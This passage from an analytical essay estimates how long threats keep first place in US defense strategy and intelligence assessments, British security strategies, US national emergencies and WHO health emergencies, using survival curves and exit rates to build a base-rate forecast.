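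The Pentagon's reasons include both a stronger rival and a weaker terrorist threat. China was modernizing its forces and putting military installations in the South China Sea, and Russia had violated its neighbors' borders. The Islamic State had lost the large parts of Iraq and Syria it had seized. In 2003 Mueller had suggested that the September 11 attacks might turn out to be an outlier, and by 2018 no later attack in the United States had come close to them. We can't tell from this one case how much each change mattered. Terrorism might have kept first place for years if China had stayed weak, even without another large attack, and Pentagon planners might have waited if the Islamic State had still held its cities.

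Terrorism stayed on the agenda. Defense Secretary Jim Mattis promised to "continue to prosecute the campaign against terrorists", as Defense One's *Mattis* (2018) reported. His department called terrorism a persistent condition and made preventing terrorist attacks on Americans and their allies one of its eleven defense objectives. The Department of Homeland Security also remained in place, working on borders, disasters and computer networks.

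One of the two replacements was Russia, the main successor state of the Soviet Union. It had returned to the top of the Pentagon's list twenty-six years after the Soviet collapse, and many Cold War alliances and weapons were still available to use against it. Whether that counts as a new threat or the return of an old one again depends on how the threat is labelled.

The public showed no more interest in the new threats than in the ones they replaced. In August 2026, drugs, terrorism, the situation with Russia and the situation with China each rounded to zero in Gallup's table. In September, terrorism rose to 1%, and nobody in the sample mentioned China. The most common answer in both months was the government or poor leadership. Evidently, a threat can be a leading one in a defense strategy even when almost nobody names it in a poll.

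### The three histories compared

| | Soviet Union | Drugs | Terrorism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designations | Truman Doctrine, 1947; NSC-68, 1950 | Nixon's declaration, 1971; Reagan's directive, 1986 | Response to the attacks of September 2001; strategy of 2002 |
| First in security policy | About 45 years, to December 1991 | Not before 2025 | About 16 years, to January 2018 |
| First in the polls | Fear of war led in January 1985, ahead of any single economic problem | May 1989 to April 1990 | Under a year from October 2001; about a month from December 2015 |
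| Likely reasons it lost first place | Better relations for the public; Soviet collapse for the government | Less attention from officials and the press | Economic worries and few attacks for the public; rivalry between states for the government |
| What came next | No single threat for almost ten years, then terrorism | The deficit, the Gulf conflict and the recession | The Iraq war and the economy in the polls; China and Russia in strategy |
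| What remained | National Security Council, Central Intelligence Agency, Department of Defense, nuclear weapons | Drug Enforcement Administration, drug policy office, a larger budget | Department of Homeland Security, a reorganized FBI |

Terrorism ranked first in official strategy for about sixteen times as long as its first spell at the top of the polls. One reason, according to Mueller, is that officials and commentators risk more by playing down a danger than by exaggerating it. If a disaster they predicted never comes, they can say the warning prevented it. In 2010, White House officials would have gained little by announcing that terrorism no longer ranked first, even though only 1% of voters named it.

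Two threats in the table ranked first in American security policy and then lost that place, after an average of about 31 years. That average is an unreliable base rate for newly named threats, since these two cases are famous partly because they lasted. A threat that leads for 45 years produces institutions, careers and histories, while one that alarms officials for a few months is easily forgotten and left out of comparisons like this one.

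Accounts of America's leading threats may leave out alarms that came to little. Mueller lists several, and few such accounts give any of them a chapter. After the communist coup in Czechoslovakia in 1948, many people expected Italy and France to be next. After Fidel Castro's victory in Cuba, they expected revolutions all over Latin America. In the 1980s Muammar Qaddafi of Libya was, in Mueller's phrase, the "devil du jour of terrorism". In 1995 a Japanese sect, Aum Shinrikyo, released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway, and then it seems to have given up terrorism.

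Mueller's list has the opposite bias, since he looked for fears that didn't come true. He concedes that some do, noting that a worse war followed the First World War. Most of the alarms on his list also never ranked first in an official strategy, so they belong in a count of threats that governments named, not of leading threats.

A few forgotten cases would greatly change the estimate. If historians had overlooked five threats that each topped some country's security agenda for a single year, adding them to the two American cases would cut the average from about 31 years to about 9, and the share lasting more than five years from 100% to 29%. Picking cases by asking what the leading threat was in a particular year also favors long-lasting threats. The Soviet Union was the leading threat on about 63% of the days between the Truman Doctrine and the 2018 strategy, so most randomly chosen dates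 would select that unusually long case. A fairer count would start from lists of threats that officials wrote before anyone knew which would last.

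## Which threats official assessments have put first since 2006

The U.S. director of national intelligence has given Congress an unclassified assessment of the main threats to the country every year since 2006 except 2020, according to The Diplomat's *What’s in the US Intelligence Community’s 2024 Annual Threat Assessment?* (2024). Officials write each edition without hindsight, so the series isn't limited to famous cases.

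The table below gives the threat that appears first in each edition and, separately, any threat that the text or the director ranked above the others.

| Editions | Threat listed first | Threat ranked above the others |
|---|---|---|
| 2006–2008 | Terrorism | Terrorism ("preeminent" in 2006 and 2007) |
| 2009 | Global economic crisis | The economic crisis, as the main near-term security concern |
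| 2010 | Cyberattacks | None |
| 2011–2012 | Terrorism | None (in 2012 the director thought a ranking virtually impossible) |
| 2013–2019 | Cyberattacks | None |
| 2020 | No public edition | |
| 2021–2024 | China | China in 2022, in the director's testimony |
| 2025–2026 | Drug cartels and other international criminals | China in 2025, as the actor most capable of threatening U.S. interests; none in 2026 |

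Five different threats have ranked first in the assessment, over seven separate spells. Terrorism returned to first place in 2011, and cyberattacks did in 2013. Of the six spells that have ended, three lasted only one or two editions, and the longest, the second for cyberattacks, lasted seven. *Intel Chiefs Testify on Global Threats, Cybersecurity and Elections* (Stransky, 2019) covers the hearing at which the director, Dan Coats, presented the last of those seven.

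Terrorism's first spell at the top is longer than the record since 2006 shows, because earlier intelligence chiefs had also put it first in their statements to Congress. The end of cyber's long spell can't be dated exactly, because there was no public edition in 2020. Donald Trump had publicly attacked his intelligence chiefs after the 2019 hearing, and the next public edition came out under his successor. China may have taken first place in a classified edition in 2020, or only in 2021.

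Three of the four threats that have come first and then lost that place still have their own passages in the 2026 edition: terrorism, cyberattacks and China. Terrorism gets about three pages, fourteen years after it last came first. The fourth threat, the economic crisis of 2009, ended and no longer appears.

These dates differ from those in American defense strategy. The Pentagon put terrorism first until January 2018, but the intelligence directors put something else first in 2009, in 2010 and in every edition of their assessment from 2013. China led the defense strategy three years before it led the assessment. Because the two series disagreed for years about the leading threat, a base rate from one shouldn't be used to forecast the other.

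China stayed first after Russia invaded Ukraine. Analysts had finished the 2022 edition a month before the invasion. The Washington Examiner's *US intelligence views China as ‘unparalleled’ long-term priority* reported that the director, Avril Haines, told a House committee after the invasion that China was still the top priority. The U.S. Intelligence Community (2023) put China first again in an edition written nearly a year into the war. In Zhu's model of public concern, coverage of a war on that scale would have drawn people away from other issues, but intelligence officials had room for both countries and gave Russia the second chapter.

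### How often first place changes

The series contains 18 pairs of editions from consecutive years. The threat in first place changed in five of them, an annual exit rate of 28%. This leaves out the change from cyberattacks to China, because there was no edition in 2020. Counting 2019 and 2021 as a pair gives six changes in 19 pairs, or 32%.

Either figure is far higher than the rate at which the American agencies in Lewis's data closed, about 3.8% a year. In a given year, a threat has been roughly seven times as likely to lose first place as an agency was to close.

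The rate is imprecise, with a standard error of about 11 percentage points even if the pairs were independent. It also depends on judgments about individual editions.

| Coding choice | Changes in 18 pairs | Annual exit rate |
|---|---|---|
| As in the first table | 5 | 28% |
| Count 2009 as terrorism | 4 | 22% |
| Count 2025 as China | 5 | 28% |
| Count 2026 as "the homeland", a new threat | 6 | 33% |
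| Suppose the 2023 edition had opened with Russia | 7 | 39% |

The first three alternatives are all defensible. Someone who doesn't regard an economic crisis as a security threat might code 2009 by the next subject in that edition, violent extremism. Someone who goes by the wording rather than the order could code 2025 as China, and the rate would stay the same because the change would move to 2026. The 2026 edition could also be coded differently, because its opening chapter, "Homeland", covers terrorism, foreign missiles and the Arctic as well as drug cartels.

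The last row is hypothetical, but it shows that mistakes matter most in the middle of a long spell. One odd edition there adds two changes, because the leading threat drops out and then returns, whereas an odd edition next to a real change may add none.

The changes were also unevenly spread, which a single rate hides. Four of the five came in the five years from 2009 to 2013, and only one came in the other 13 pairs. A forecaster in 2013 would have estimated a rate of 57% from the pairs then available (four changes in seven), but cyberattacks stayed first for the rest of the decade.

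### What a new president changes

The 2009, 2017, 2021 and 2025 editions were the first under a new president. The threat in first place changed from the previous edition in three of those four, and in three of the other 15 pairs of consecutive editions. These counts treat 2019 and 2021 as consecutive.

| | Pairs | Changes | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First edition under a new president | 4 | 3 | 75% |
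| All other editions | 15 | 3 | 20% |

If the six changes had fallen at random among the 19 pairs, at least three would have landed on those four editions about 7% of the time. So the pattern is suggestive, but luck could explain it. Recoding 2025 as China would leave two changes in those four pairs and four in the other 15, which would remove most of the difference.

The three changes also have other explanations. Barack Obama took office a few months after the financial crash of 2008, and any president's intelligence chief might have opened with the economy. In 2021 Joe Biden's administration moved China to the top, but the Pentagon had put China first under Trump three years earlier. Delaney, in *US intelligence assessment moves China to the top of the threat list*, described the first assessment of Biden's presidency as picking up where Trump's administration had left off. That leaves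 2025 as the clearest case of a new government reordering the list to match its own priorities. In 2017 Trump also replaced a president of the other party, but the assessment still opened with cyberattacks.

A new director may affect which threat comes first as much as a new president does. Directors presented their first annual edition in 2008, 2009, 2011, 2017, 2021 and 2025, and first place changed in four of those six. It changed in only two of the other 13 pairs of consecutive editions. James Clapper's first edition, in 2011, moved terrorism back to first place although Obama was still president. But most new directors arrive with new presidents, so 19 pairs are too few to separate the two effects.

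The next edition certain to come from a new president is due in 2029. A threat that leads in 2026 is probably more likely to keep first place until then than to keep it for the year after.

### How the layout decides the order

The way an assessment is organized can determine which threat comes first. The 2019 edition covered global threats before regions, so no country could have come first, however dangerous officials thought it was. China and Russia shared about two-thirds of a page in the regional part, according to Overt Defense's *US Intelligence Community Releases Annual Threat Assessment* (2021).

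In 2021 the director's office reversed the arrangement. ODNI (2021) opened with separate chapters on China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, and discussed weapons and technology mainly within them. Much of the material on cyberattacks moved into the chapters on the countries responsible, though a short separate section remained on page 20. Cyberattacks had led seven editions in a row, but had almost no chance of leading another under the new layout. We can't tell how much of this demotion came about because the office judged the danger to be lower.

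The starting pages of three subjects show how far a change of layout can move a threat.

| Edition | Drugs and organized crime | China | Climate and environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 21 | 6 | 18 |
| 2023 | 30 | 6 | 22 |
| 2024 | 36 | 7 | 33 |
| 2025 | 5 | 9 | No section |
| 2026 | 5 | 21, within a section on Asia | No section |

Organized crime moved from page 36 of the U.S. Annual Threat Assessment in 2024 to page 5 in 2025, while deaths from synthetic opioids were falling by about a third. The 2024 edition (U.S. Intelligence Community, 2024) began with hostile states and left criminals and terrorists to the end, but the 2025 edition put criminals and terrorists first. Senator Tom Cotton, who chaired the intelligence committee, believed the 2025 edition was the first to lead with drug cartels, according to Global Relay's *Lethal drugs the focus of Annual Threat Assessment from US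 Intelligence*.

ODNI's *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2025) puts drug traffickers first but gives them about one page, compared with seven for China. Geopolitical Futures' *America's New Threat Assessment* took the same edition to mean that China was the biggest threat. Tulsi Gabbard, the director, had supported both readings in *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (Gabbard 2025), telling senators that criminals and terrorists threatened Americans "most immediately and directly", but that China was the country's most capable strategic competitor. When the most urgent threat is not the largest, a list can put only one of them first.

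The 2021, 2023 and 2024 editions include a note that the order "does not necessarily indicate their relative importance". The note is missing from the 2025 and 2026 editions.

Gabbard (2026), in *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to SSCI*, told the Senate intelligence committee that the order of threats in the 2026 assessment followed the priorities in the president's National Security Strategy, beginning with threats to the homeland. The assessment (U.S. Intelligence Community, 2026) opens with a chapter on the homeland, then covers technology, including AI, before military threats and the regions of the world. It names six "top concerns" for the homeland: organized crime, drug trafficking, migration, Islamist ideology and terrorism, competition between major powers, and weapons of mass destruction.

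This makes the 2026 edition weaker evidence than it seems. If the intelligence agencies arrange their assessment to match an existing White House strategy, the two documents reflect one decision, and treating them as separate designations of drug cartels would count that decision twice. The link also helps explain the effect of a new president, who usually brings a new strategy.

The order is still meaningful, because officials who move states or criminals to the front of a report know that Congress and reporters will notice. The 28% exit rate measures how often a threat loses the most prominent position in a document. That position changes more easily than analysts' beliefs about which threat is most dangerous, so the rate is probably too high for forecasting changes in those beliefs.

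### Climate change as a removal

Officials usually rank an old threat lower but keep mentioning it. Climate change is an exception, because they stopped mentioning it in the assessment while the problem was still getting worse.

Sikorsky (2025), in *2025 Annual Threat Assessment First in Over A Decade to Omit Climate*, traces climate change in the assessments back to 2009, when the assessment predicted that it would affect the United States mostly through its effects on other countries. The 2017, 2018 and 2019 editions, all from Trump's first term, also included environmental dangers. The 2019 edition listed droughts, floods, wildfires and rising seas.

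Climate change became more prominent under Biden. The introduction to the 2021 edition gave climate change as its example of a danger that needs attention now to prevent something worse. In 2023 it had its own chapter, directly after the four hostile states and nine pages before terrorism. The 2024 edition reduced that chapter to a section called "Environmental Change and Extreme Weather", well inside a part on transnational issues. Climate change had therefore already lost prominence before it disappeared under Trump.

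The 2025 edition didn't mention climate change. At the hearing, Senator Angus King asked Gabbard whether climate change had been solved, and why it was missing when all 11 previous reports had included it, Asia Times reported. There was no public edition in 2020, so those 11 reports go back to 2013, and climate change had appeared in every public edition for at least twelve years. Gabbard answered that she had focused on "the most extreme and critical direct threats". She said she didn't recall telling analysts to avoid the subject, according to Time.

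The 2026 assessment again omitted climate change. Sikorsky (2026), in *US Intelligence Community’s 2026 Annual Threat Assessment Ignores Climate Change*, found that it came closest to the subject in a sentence about extreme weather driving migration. It has a whole section on the Arctic, which several countries want to use as it becomes more accessible, but no explanation of why access is increasing.

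During 2025 Gabbard also eliminated most of the National Intelligence Council's office on climate and the environment, which she accused of pursuing a political agenda. Sikorsky, who writes for a research group that wants governments to take climate risks more seriously, considers the cuts a politicization of intelligence. Whichever of them is right, the case counts against the accumulation view, because a government ended the designation and most of the office within a year. It fits Lewis's finding that agencies are at greater risk under a president from a different party.

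Climate change stayed in the assessment throughout Trump's first term, so party can't be the whole explanation for its removal. In his second term, by contrast, the director wanted a narrower list. The foreword to the 2026 edition warns against thinking that every problem in the world threatens the United States directly or matters equally. The 2009 edition had described climate change as a threat that works slowly and mostly through other countries, and such a threat is easy to drop under the 2026 rule.

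Other governments were moving the opposite way. Germany published an intelligence assessment of climate risk in 2024, and Britain released a report on nature loss and security in early 2026. One country's decision to drop a threat may be a poor guide to how long it will stay on agendas elsewhere.

### Britain's tiers and strategies

British governments have published national security strategies less often. In 2010 a new coalition government sorted fifteen kinds of risk into three tiers by likelihood and potential harm, instead of listing them in a single order. Its successor repeated the exercise in 2015.

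| Top tier in 2010 | Top tier in 2015 |
|---|---|
| Terrorism | Terrorism |
| Cyberattacks and large-scale cybercrime | Cyberattacks and cybercrime |
| A military crisis between states that draws in Britain | International military conflict |
| A major accident or natural hazard, such as flooding or pandemic flu | Major natural hazards |
| | Public health, including pandemics |
| | Instability overseas |

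Only the accidents that had shared a heading with floods and pandemics left the top tier in those five years. Public health became a separate top-tier entry when an existing risk was split, and instability overseas moved up from the second tier. Over the same period, the top-ranked threat in the American assessment changed twice.

The difference comes largely from the format. British officials could promote one threat without demoting another because a tier can grow. Space on the first page of the American list is limited, so moving one threat there can push another off it.

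The British government's 2021 strategy didn't sort threats into tiers, which makes later changes harder to follow. It described Russia as the most acute threat to Britain's security, but it also made climate change and biodiversity loss the government's "number one international priority". The 2023 update made the Russian threat to European security the most pressing priority, and climate change the leading priority among issues that aren't about a particular country.

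Terrorism headed the top tier in 2010 and 2015. If we count it as the leading threat in those years and Russia as the leader from 2021, first place changed once in fifteen years. That is about 7% a year, a quarter of the American rate. If we count climate change as the leader in 2021 instead, first place changed twice, or 13% a year.

But Britain published only five of these documents between 2010 and 2025, so the leading threat had only four chances to change. It changed once or twice, a rate of 25% or 50% per document, which is close to the American figure or above it. Leading threats in Britain appear to last partly because years pass between strategies.

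After the governing party changed in 2024, the new Labour government kept Russia as the leading threat in its 2025 strategy. It also warned that Britain had to prepare for a direct threat to its own territory, possibly in wartime. In 2010, a conventional military attack on Britain had been in the lowest of the three tiers.

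## How long formally declared emergencies last

Declared emergencies have exact legal dates, unlike rankings. American presidents have declared about ninety national emergencies since 1979, and half of such emergencies can be expected to last more than 19 years. The World Health Organization (WHO) has declared nine international health emergencies since 2009, and most of those that have ended lasted less than a year and a half.

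### Why Congress made emergencies expire

In 1971 Senator Charles Mathias proposed studying what would happen if the United States ended the only national emergency known to be in force, which Harry Truman had declared in December 1950 during the Korean War. The resulting committee soon found three more still in force: Franklin Roosevelt's over the banking crisis of March 1933, and two that Richard Nixon had declared, over a postal strike in 1970 and over currency and trade in 1971. The Senate Special Committee on National Emergencies and Delegated Emergency Powers (1976) counted 470 laws that gave a president special powers during an emergency, and reported that most living Americans had spent their whole lives under emergency rule.

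Older emergency declarations had no expiry date. Roosevelt's was still in force four decades after the bank panic because nobody had ended it, and senators had lost track of it.

The National Emergencies Act of 1976 reversed the default, so a new emergency now lapses after a year unless the president renews it. Title 50 of the U.S. Code also requires each house of Congress to meet every six months to consider a vote on ending the emergency.

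At first, Congress could end an emergency without the president's signature. The Supreme Court ruled that kind of vote unconstitutional in 1983, and Congress now has to pass a joint resolution, which the president can veto. Ending an emergency against a president's wishes therefore takes a two-thirds vote in both houses, as *One Emergency After Another* (Diamond, 2026) explains. In 2019, both houses voted to end Donald Trump's emergency at the Mexican border. He vetoed the resolution, and Congress didn't have the votes to override him, according to The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting*.

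In 1977 Congress passed a second law, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets a president freeze property and block transactions to deal with a foreign threat. It is the legal basis for most American sanctions. A House report on the bill stated that "emergencies are by their nature rare and brief". Casey, Rennack and Elsea (2024), in *The International Emergency Economic Powers Act*, a Congressional Research Service study, found that emergencies under the law have since become more frequent and longer. They are more frequent partly because the law requires a separate declaration for each new threat.

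### A survival curve for 91 declarations

The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act*, as it stood in late June 2026, lists 91 declarations. The first is Jimmy Carter's of November 1979, over the hostage crisis in Iran. The estimates below follow these rules:

- Each declaration is one spell, even if a later one covers the same threat. Casey and colleagues also count this way.
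- Observation ends on June 24, 2026. Emergencies still running then are censored.
- If nobody ever renewed or ended an emergency, it ended on its first anniversary. This applies to four declarations, including Barack Obama's on swine flu in 2009.
- Six recent orders have passed an anniversary with no renewal notice in the list, and count as still running. One is an amendment to an earlier order, and the president modified three others after their anniversary, so the White House evidently considered those three to be in force.
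- An emergency over Russian uranium ended in June 2012, the date that Casey and colleagues give, rather than in 2013 as in the list.
- A two-month gap in an Iran emergency in 2018, caused by the timing of a renewal notice, doesn't count as an ending.

Under these rules, 38 emergencies have ended and 53 are still in force. As a check, the same rules give 42 emergencies in force in January 2024, which matches the count by Casey and colleagues. They count slightly more declarations in total because they include two that the Brennan Center leaves out, one over hurricanes in 1992 and one that released feed grain in 1996.

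The table gives Kaplan–Meier estimates for the whole list and for several parts of it.

| Group | Declared | Ended | Beyond 1 year | Beyond 5 years | Beyond 10 years | Median length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All declarations | 91 | 38 | 88% | 72% | 63% | 19 years |
| Under the sanctions law | 82 | 34 | 89% | 74% | 65% | 19 years |
| All others | 9 | 4 | 78% | 47% | 47% | 3 years |
| Declared 1979–1994 | 20 | 18 | 75% | 45% | 25% | 4 years |
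| Declared since 1995 | 71 | 20 | 91% | 80% | 78% | 25 years |
| All, if the six unrenewed orders lapsed after a year | 91 | 44 | 81% | 66% | 58% | 14 years |

The estimated median duration for the full list is 19.4 years, when the curve drops below 50%, but only 17 emergencies are still under observation at that point. The five- and ten-year estimates are more reliable, with standard errors of about 5 and 6 percentage points. Even these standard errors are somewhat too small, because emergencies don't always end independently. For example, a single order in May 2003 ended three that concerned the former Yugoslavia.

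Leaving out the emergencies still in force would greatly understate how long emergencies last. The 38 that have ended had a median length of three years, but the estimated median is 19 years when the ongoing ones are included.

The 91 emergencies were observed for a total of about 871 years and ended at a rate of 4.4% a year. That is close to the 3.8% for the agencies in Lewis's data and far below the 28% rate at which threats lose first place in the intelligence assessment. The rate falls as emergencies age. About 12% end by their first anniversary, about 5% a year end between the first and fifth anniversaries, and between 2% and 3% a year end after that. An emergency that has lasted five years has an 88% chance of lasting another five.

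Emergencies declared since 1995 have lasted much longer than earlier ones, with 80% lasting beyond five years compared with 45% of the earlier group. Five of the early declarations were stopgaps that kept export controls in force, which explains part of the gap, but excluding them raises the early group's share only to 53%. The figures for 1995 onward are therefore probably the better guide to how long a new emergency will last.

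If anything, the curve understates how long presidents treat a threat as an emergency. In at least five of the 38 endings, a new declaration on the same subject replaced the old one within days. George H. W. Bush declared an emergency over chemical and biological weapons in November 1990. Bill Clinton replaced it in 1994 with a broader one that also covers nuclear weapons and is still in force. These count as two emergencies, one lasting four years and the other more than 31, though the United States has had an emergency over weapons proliferation for more than 35 years without a break.

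Because presidents declare emergencies faster than they end them, the number in force has grown steadily.

| Date | Emergencies in force |
|---|---|
| January 1990 | 5 |
| January 2000 | 16 |
| January 2010 | 23 |
| January 2020 | 34 |
| June 2026 | 53 (47 without the six unrenewed orders) |

Formally declared emergencies are the clearest American case of threats accumulating on the policy agenda, and this has happened under a law that Congress passed to stop emergencies from piling up.

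### Emergencies outside the sanctions law

Only nine of the listed emergencies don't rely on the sanctions law. The Brennan Center marks seven of them with an asterisk. It doesn't mark the other two, declared in 2025 over energy and the border, but Diamond treats both as outside the sanctions law.

| Subject | Declared | Ended | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ships near Cuba | March 1996 | Still running | 30 years so far |
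| Attacks of September 11 | September 2001 | Still running | 25 years so far |
| Hurricane Katrina | September 2005 | November 2005 | 8 weeks |
| Swine flu | October 2009 | October 2010 (lapsed) | 1 year |
| Mexican border | February 2019 | January 2021 | 1.9 years |
| COVID-19 | March 2020 | April 2023 | 3.1 years |
| Russian-affiliated ships | April 2022 | Still running | 4 years so far |
| Energy supply | January 2025 | Still running | 1.4 years so far |
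| Mexican border, again | January 2025 | Still running | 1.4 years so far |

(The Katrina order is a borderline case. The Brennan Center first left it out because it didn't cite the 1976 act, then added it because the order that revoked it did.)

Nine cases are too few for a reliable curve, but the table suggests why the median is so much shorter. The emergencies declared over a hurricane and two epidemics ended after those threats eased, while the ones that have lasted for decades concern Cuba and terrorism. Goitein (2025) writes in *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule* that before 2019 presidents rarely declared emergencies outside the sanctions law, and did so only in response to sudden events. Trump's 2019 border declaration broke with this practice, since unlawful crossings had not suddenly surged.

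The border emergency also shows that a change of president can end an emergency or bring it back. Trump renewed it in January 2021, five days before he left office, and Joe Biden ended it on his first day, according to the Federation of American Scientists (2021). Trump declared it again on his first day back in 2025. Similarly, Trump declared an emergency over the International Criminal Court in 2020, Biden ended it in 2021 and Trump declared a new one in 2025. In these cases the country's assessment of the threat depended heavily on which party held the White House. But the number of old emergencies still in force shows that most survive a change of party.

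### Old threats that are still emergencies

Threats that lost first place long ago are still legal emergencies.

| Threat | Emergency declared | Latest renewal in the June 2026 list | Last ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons proliferation | November 1994 | November 2025 | Not since at least 2006 in the intelligence assessment |
| Drug traffickers centered in Colombia | October 1995 | October 2025 | April 1990 in the polls |
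| Terrorism | September 2001 (two declarations) | August and September 2025 | January 2018 in defense strategy |
| Cyberattacks | April 2015 | March 2026 | 2019 in the intelligence assessment |

Terrorism stopped being the top priority in defense strategy after about sixteen years, but both of the emergencies declared over it have lasted about twenty-five, so their legal status evidently doesn't depend on the threat's rank.

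Renewal also doesn't show that officials are paying much attention to the threat. The president's notice doesn't have to present new evidence, and Diamond points out that Trump extended the energy emergency in January 2026 without further explanation. Casey and colleagues report that some experts consider the process a formality.

Ending an emergency takes more thought, because it can release frozen property or remove the legal basis for other measures. According to Casey and colleagues, the 1979 emergency over Iran is still in force mostly so that the government can settle who owns the former Shah's disputed assets. In 2014 Obama ended the substantive parts of an order that protected Iraqi property but left the emergency in place, and presidents have renewed it every year since. Trump renewed the 2025 emergency over trade deficits in March 2026, even though the Supreme Court had ruled in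 February that the sanctions law didn't allow the tariffs he had based on it.

New orders under an existing emergency are probably better evidence of attention than renewals. Presidents changed the order on cyberattacks five times between 2016 and 2025, while the last listed change to the 1995 drug order was in 2003 and dealt with the transfer of duties between departments. When the government turned its attention back to drugs, it kept the 1995 emergency in place and declared new ones, over the global drug trade in 2021 and over cartels in January 2025. A researcher who looked only at renewals of the 1995 emergency would have missed both the long period of low attention and the revival.

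### The 2023 order on Chinese technology

One emergency still in effect is directly about AI. On August 9, 2023, Biden declared an emergency over progress by "countries of concern" in sensitive technologies, and restricted American investment in Chinese companies working on AI, advanced chips and quantum technology. The declaration covers the threat from a rival's use of AI, not dangers AI might pose regardless of who uses it.

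Trump renewed the order in August 2025, so it survived one change of party and stayed in force until August 2026, when it needed another renewal. But he revoked Biden's October 2023 order on the safe development of AI on his first day back in office. That order had amended the existing emergency over cyberattacks, which continued without it, but hadn't declared a new one.

On the curve for emergencies declared since 1995, one that has lasted almost three years has about an 87% chance of lasting ten. But most cases on that curve target foreign governments or armed groups, and emergencies over technology and supply chains have a more mixed record. In 2019 and 2020 Trump declared four that closely resemble the investment order. Two of them, over communications technology and Chinese military companies, are still running. The other two, over electrical equipment and critical minerals, lapsed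 in 2021 because Biden didn't renew them. Four cases are too few for a separate estimate, but they suggest that 87% may be too high.

### WHO's health emergencies

WHO's director-general can declare a "public health emergency of international concern" after consulting the affected countries and a committee of outside experts. The accompanying recommendations expire after three months unless the director-general extends them, so the committee usually meets every few months to consider whether the event still qualifies.

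WHO first declared a public health emergency of international concern in 2009. It declared its ninth on May 17, 2026, over an Ebola epidemic in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda. After the emergency committee's second meeting in August, the director-general decided that the epidemic still qualified, according to WHO's *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee on the epidemic of Ebola* (2026).

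| Disease | Declared | Ended | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swine flu | April 2009 | August 2010 | 1.3 years |
| Polio | May 2014 | Still running in May 2026 | 12 years so far |
| Ebola, West Africa | August 2014 | March 2016 | 1.6 years |
| Zika | February 2016 | November 2016 | 0.8 years |
| Ebola, Congo | July 2019 | June 2020 | 0.9 years |
| COVID-19 | January 2020 | May 2023 | 3.3 years |
| Mpox | July 2022 | May 2023 | 0.8 years |
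| Mpox, again | August 2024 | September 2025 | 1.1 years |
| Ebola, Congo and Uganda | May 2026 | Still running in August 2026 | 3 months so far |

The survival curve for formally declared emergencies falls to 50% after about 13 months. The estimated chance of lasting more than one year is 63%. The estimate is 13% for both five and ten years, and those two figures depend entirely on polio.

| | Beyond 1 year | Beyond 5 years | Beyond 10 years | Median length |
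|---|---|---|---|---|
| American emergencies | 88% | 72% | 63% | 19 years |
| WHO emergencies | 63% | 13% | 13% | 13 months |

Expiry is formally the default in both systems, so the difference comes more from who has to act and what they have to show. An American president can renew an emergency alone, and nobody has to find that the threat is still extraordinary, so expiry is mostly a paperwork deadline. The uranium emergency lapsed in 2012 because the notice didn't appear in time, and Obama declared a new one four days later. Of the 38 American emergencies that have ended, presidents ended 32 by order, and only five ended through a missed or abandoned renewal. The other, over COVID-19, ended through a resolution of Congress that Biden signed.

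WHO's director-general, by contrast, must regularly ask outside experts whether an event still meets published criteria. This means that people with no stake in the emergency powers can recommend ending them, and that someone has to explain any decision to continue an emergency.

The procedures probably explain only part of the gap, though. Both systems declared emergencies for two diseases, and the lengths were similar. The COVID-19 emergency lasted 3.1 years in the United States and 3.3 years at WHO, and the swine flu emergency lasted 1.0 and 1.3 years. If annual renewal by the president made every emergency last, the American ones should have continued long after WHO's ended. Epidemics usually subside, and officials can see this in case counts, but most American emergencies are about hostile governments and armed groups, which may remain hostile for decades.

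Polio is the health emergency that most resembles them, because the virus has kept spreading across borders. When the director-general declared the emergency in 2014, he asked for a review every three months. The committee had met 45 times by May 2026, according to the Global Polio Eradication Initiative's *Public Health Emergency Status*, and the emergency continued after every review. Frequent review doesn't guarantee a short emergency. Review probably matters most when the original danger has passed but the government still finds the legal powers useful, as with the Shah's assets.

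## Turning the record into a forecast

If a government has just ranked a new threat first and we know nothing else about it, the exit rates from the preceding sections are enough for a rough forecast. Nobody seems to have published a base rate for how long leading threats last, so the figures here are new calculations. In the closest published work, Lawfare's *Additional Thoughts on the DNI's Annual Threat Assessment* (2015), the political scientist Amy Zegart compared the order of threats in several American assessments but didn't calculate a rate.

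If a threat has the same chance of losing a status every year, its chance of keeping that status for *n* years is

(1 − *r*)ⁿ

where *r* is the annual exit rate. First place in the American intelligence assessment changed in 5 of 18 pairs of consecutive editions, so *r* is 5/18, or 28%. The chance of still ranking first after five years is (13/18)⁵, or about 20%.

| Status | Annual exit rate | After 1 year | After 5 years | After 10 years |
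|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranks first in the intelligence assessment | 28% | 72% | 20% | 4% |
| Is still named there | 2.3% | 98% | 89% | 79% |
| Has a legal emergency in force | 4.4% | 96% | 80% | 64% |
| Has its own office | 3.8% | 96% | 82% | 68% |
| Has an emergency or an office | | 96% to nearly 100% | 82–96% | 68–88% |

A new leading threat will therefore probably lose first place within about two years, but officials will probably still name it a decade later.

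The last row is a range because emergencies and offices may not end independently. If they ended independently, the chance of losing both within ten years would be 36% × 32%, or about 12%. If they tended to end together, for example when a new president wanted to drop the whole subject, starting with both instead of one would do little to raise the chance that at least one survived. The last three rows also assume that the government declared an emergency or created an office, which it often doesn't.

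The rate for still being named is based on the five threats that have come first in the assessment since 2006. Counting from the year each one first came top, they add up to about 43 years of observation. Only the economic crisis of 2009 has dropped out, which gives a rate of 1 in 43, or 2.3% a year. This assumes that the crisis dropped out in 2010, although "Economics" was still seventh of the eight global threats that Zegart listed from the 2015 edition.

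Her list also provides a check, because officials wrote it without knowing which threats would last. At least four of its eight threats (cyberattacks, terrorism, weapons of mass destruction and organized crime) were still in the 2026 edition. Even if the other four had all been dropped, the exit rate over the eleven years would be about 6% a year. At that rate, a threat would have a 53% chance of still being named after ten years, instead of 79%.

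### How few cases there are

First place changed in only five of 18 pairs, so the exit rate is uncertain. If the true rate were below 10%, five or more changes would happen less than 2.5% of the time. If it were above 53%, five or fewer would be just as unlikely. The range from 10% to 53% is a 95% interval, and the same method gives intervals for the other statuses.

| Status | 95% interval for the exit rate | After 5 years | After 10 years |
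|---|---|---|---|
| Ranks first | 10–53% | 2–60% | 0–36% |
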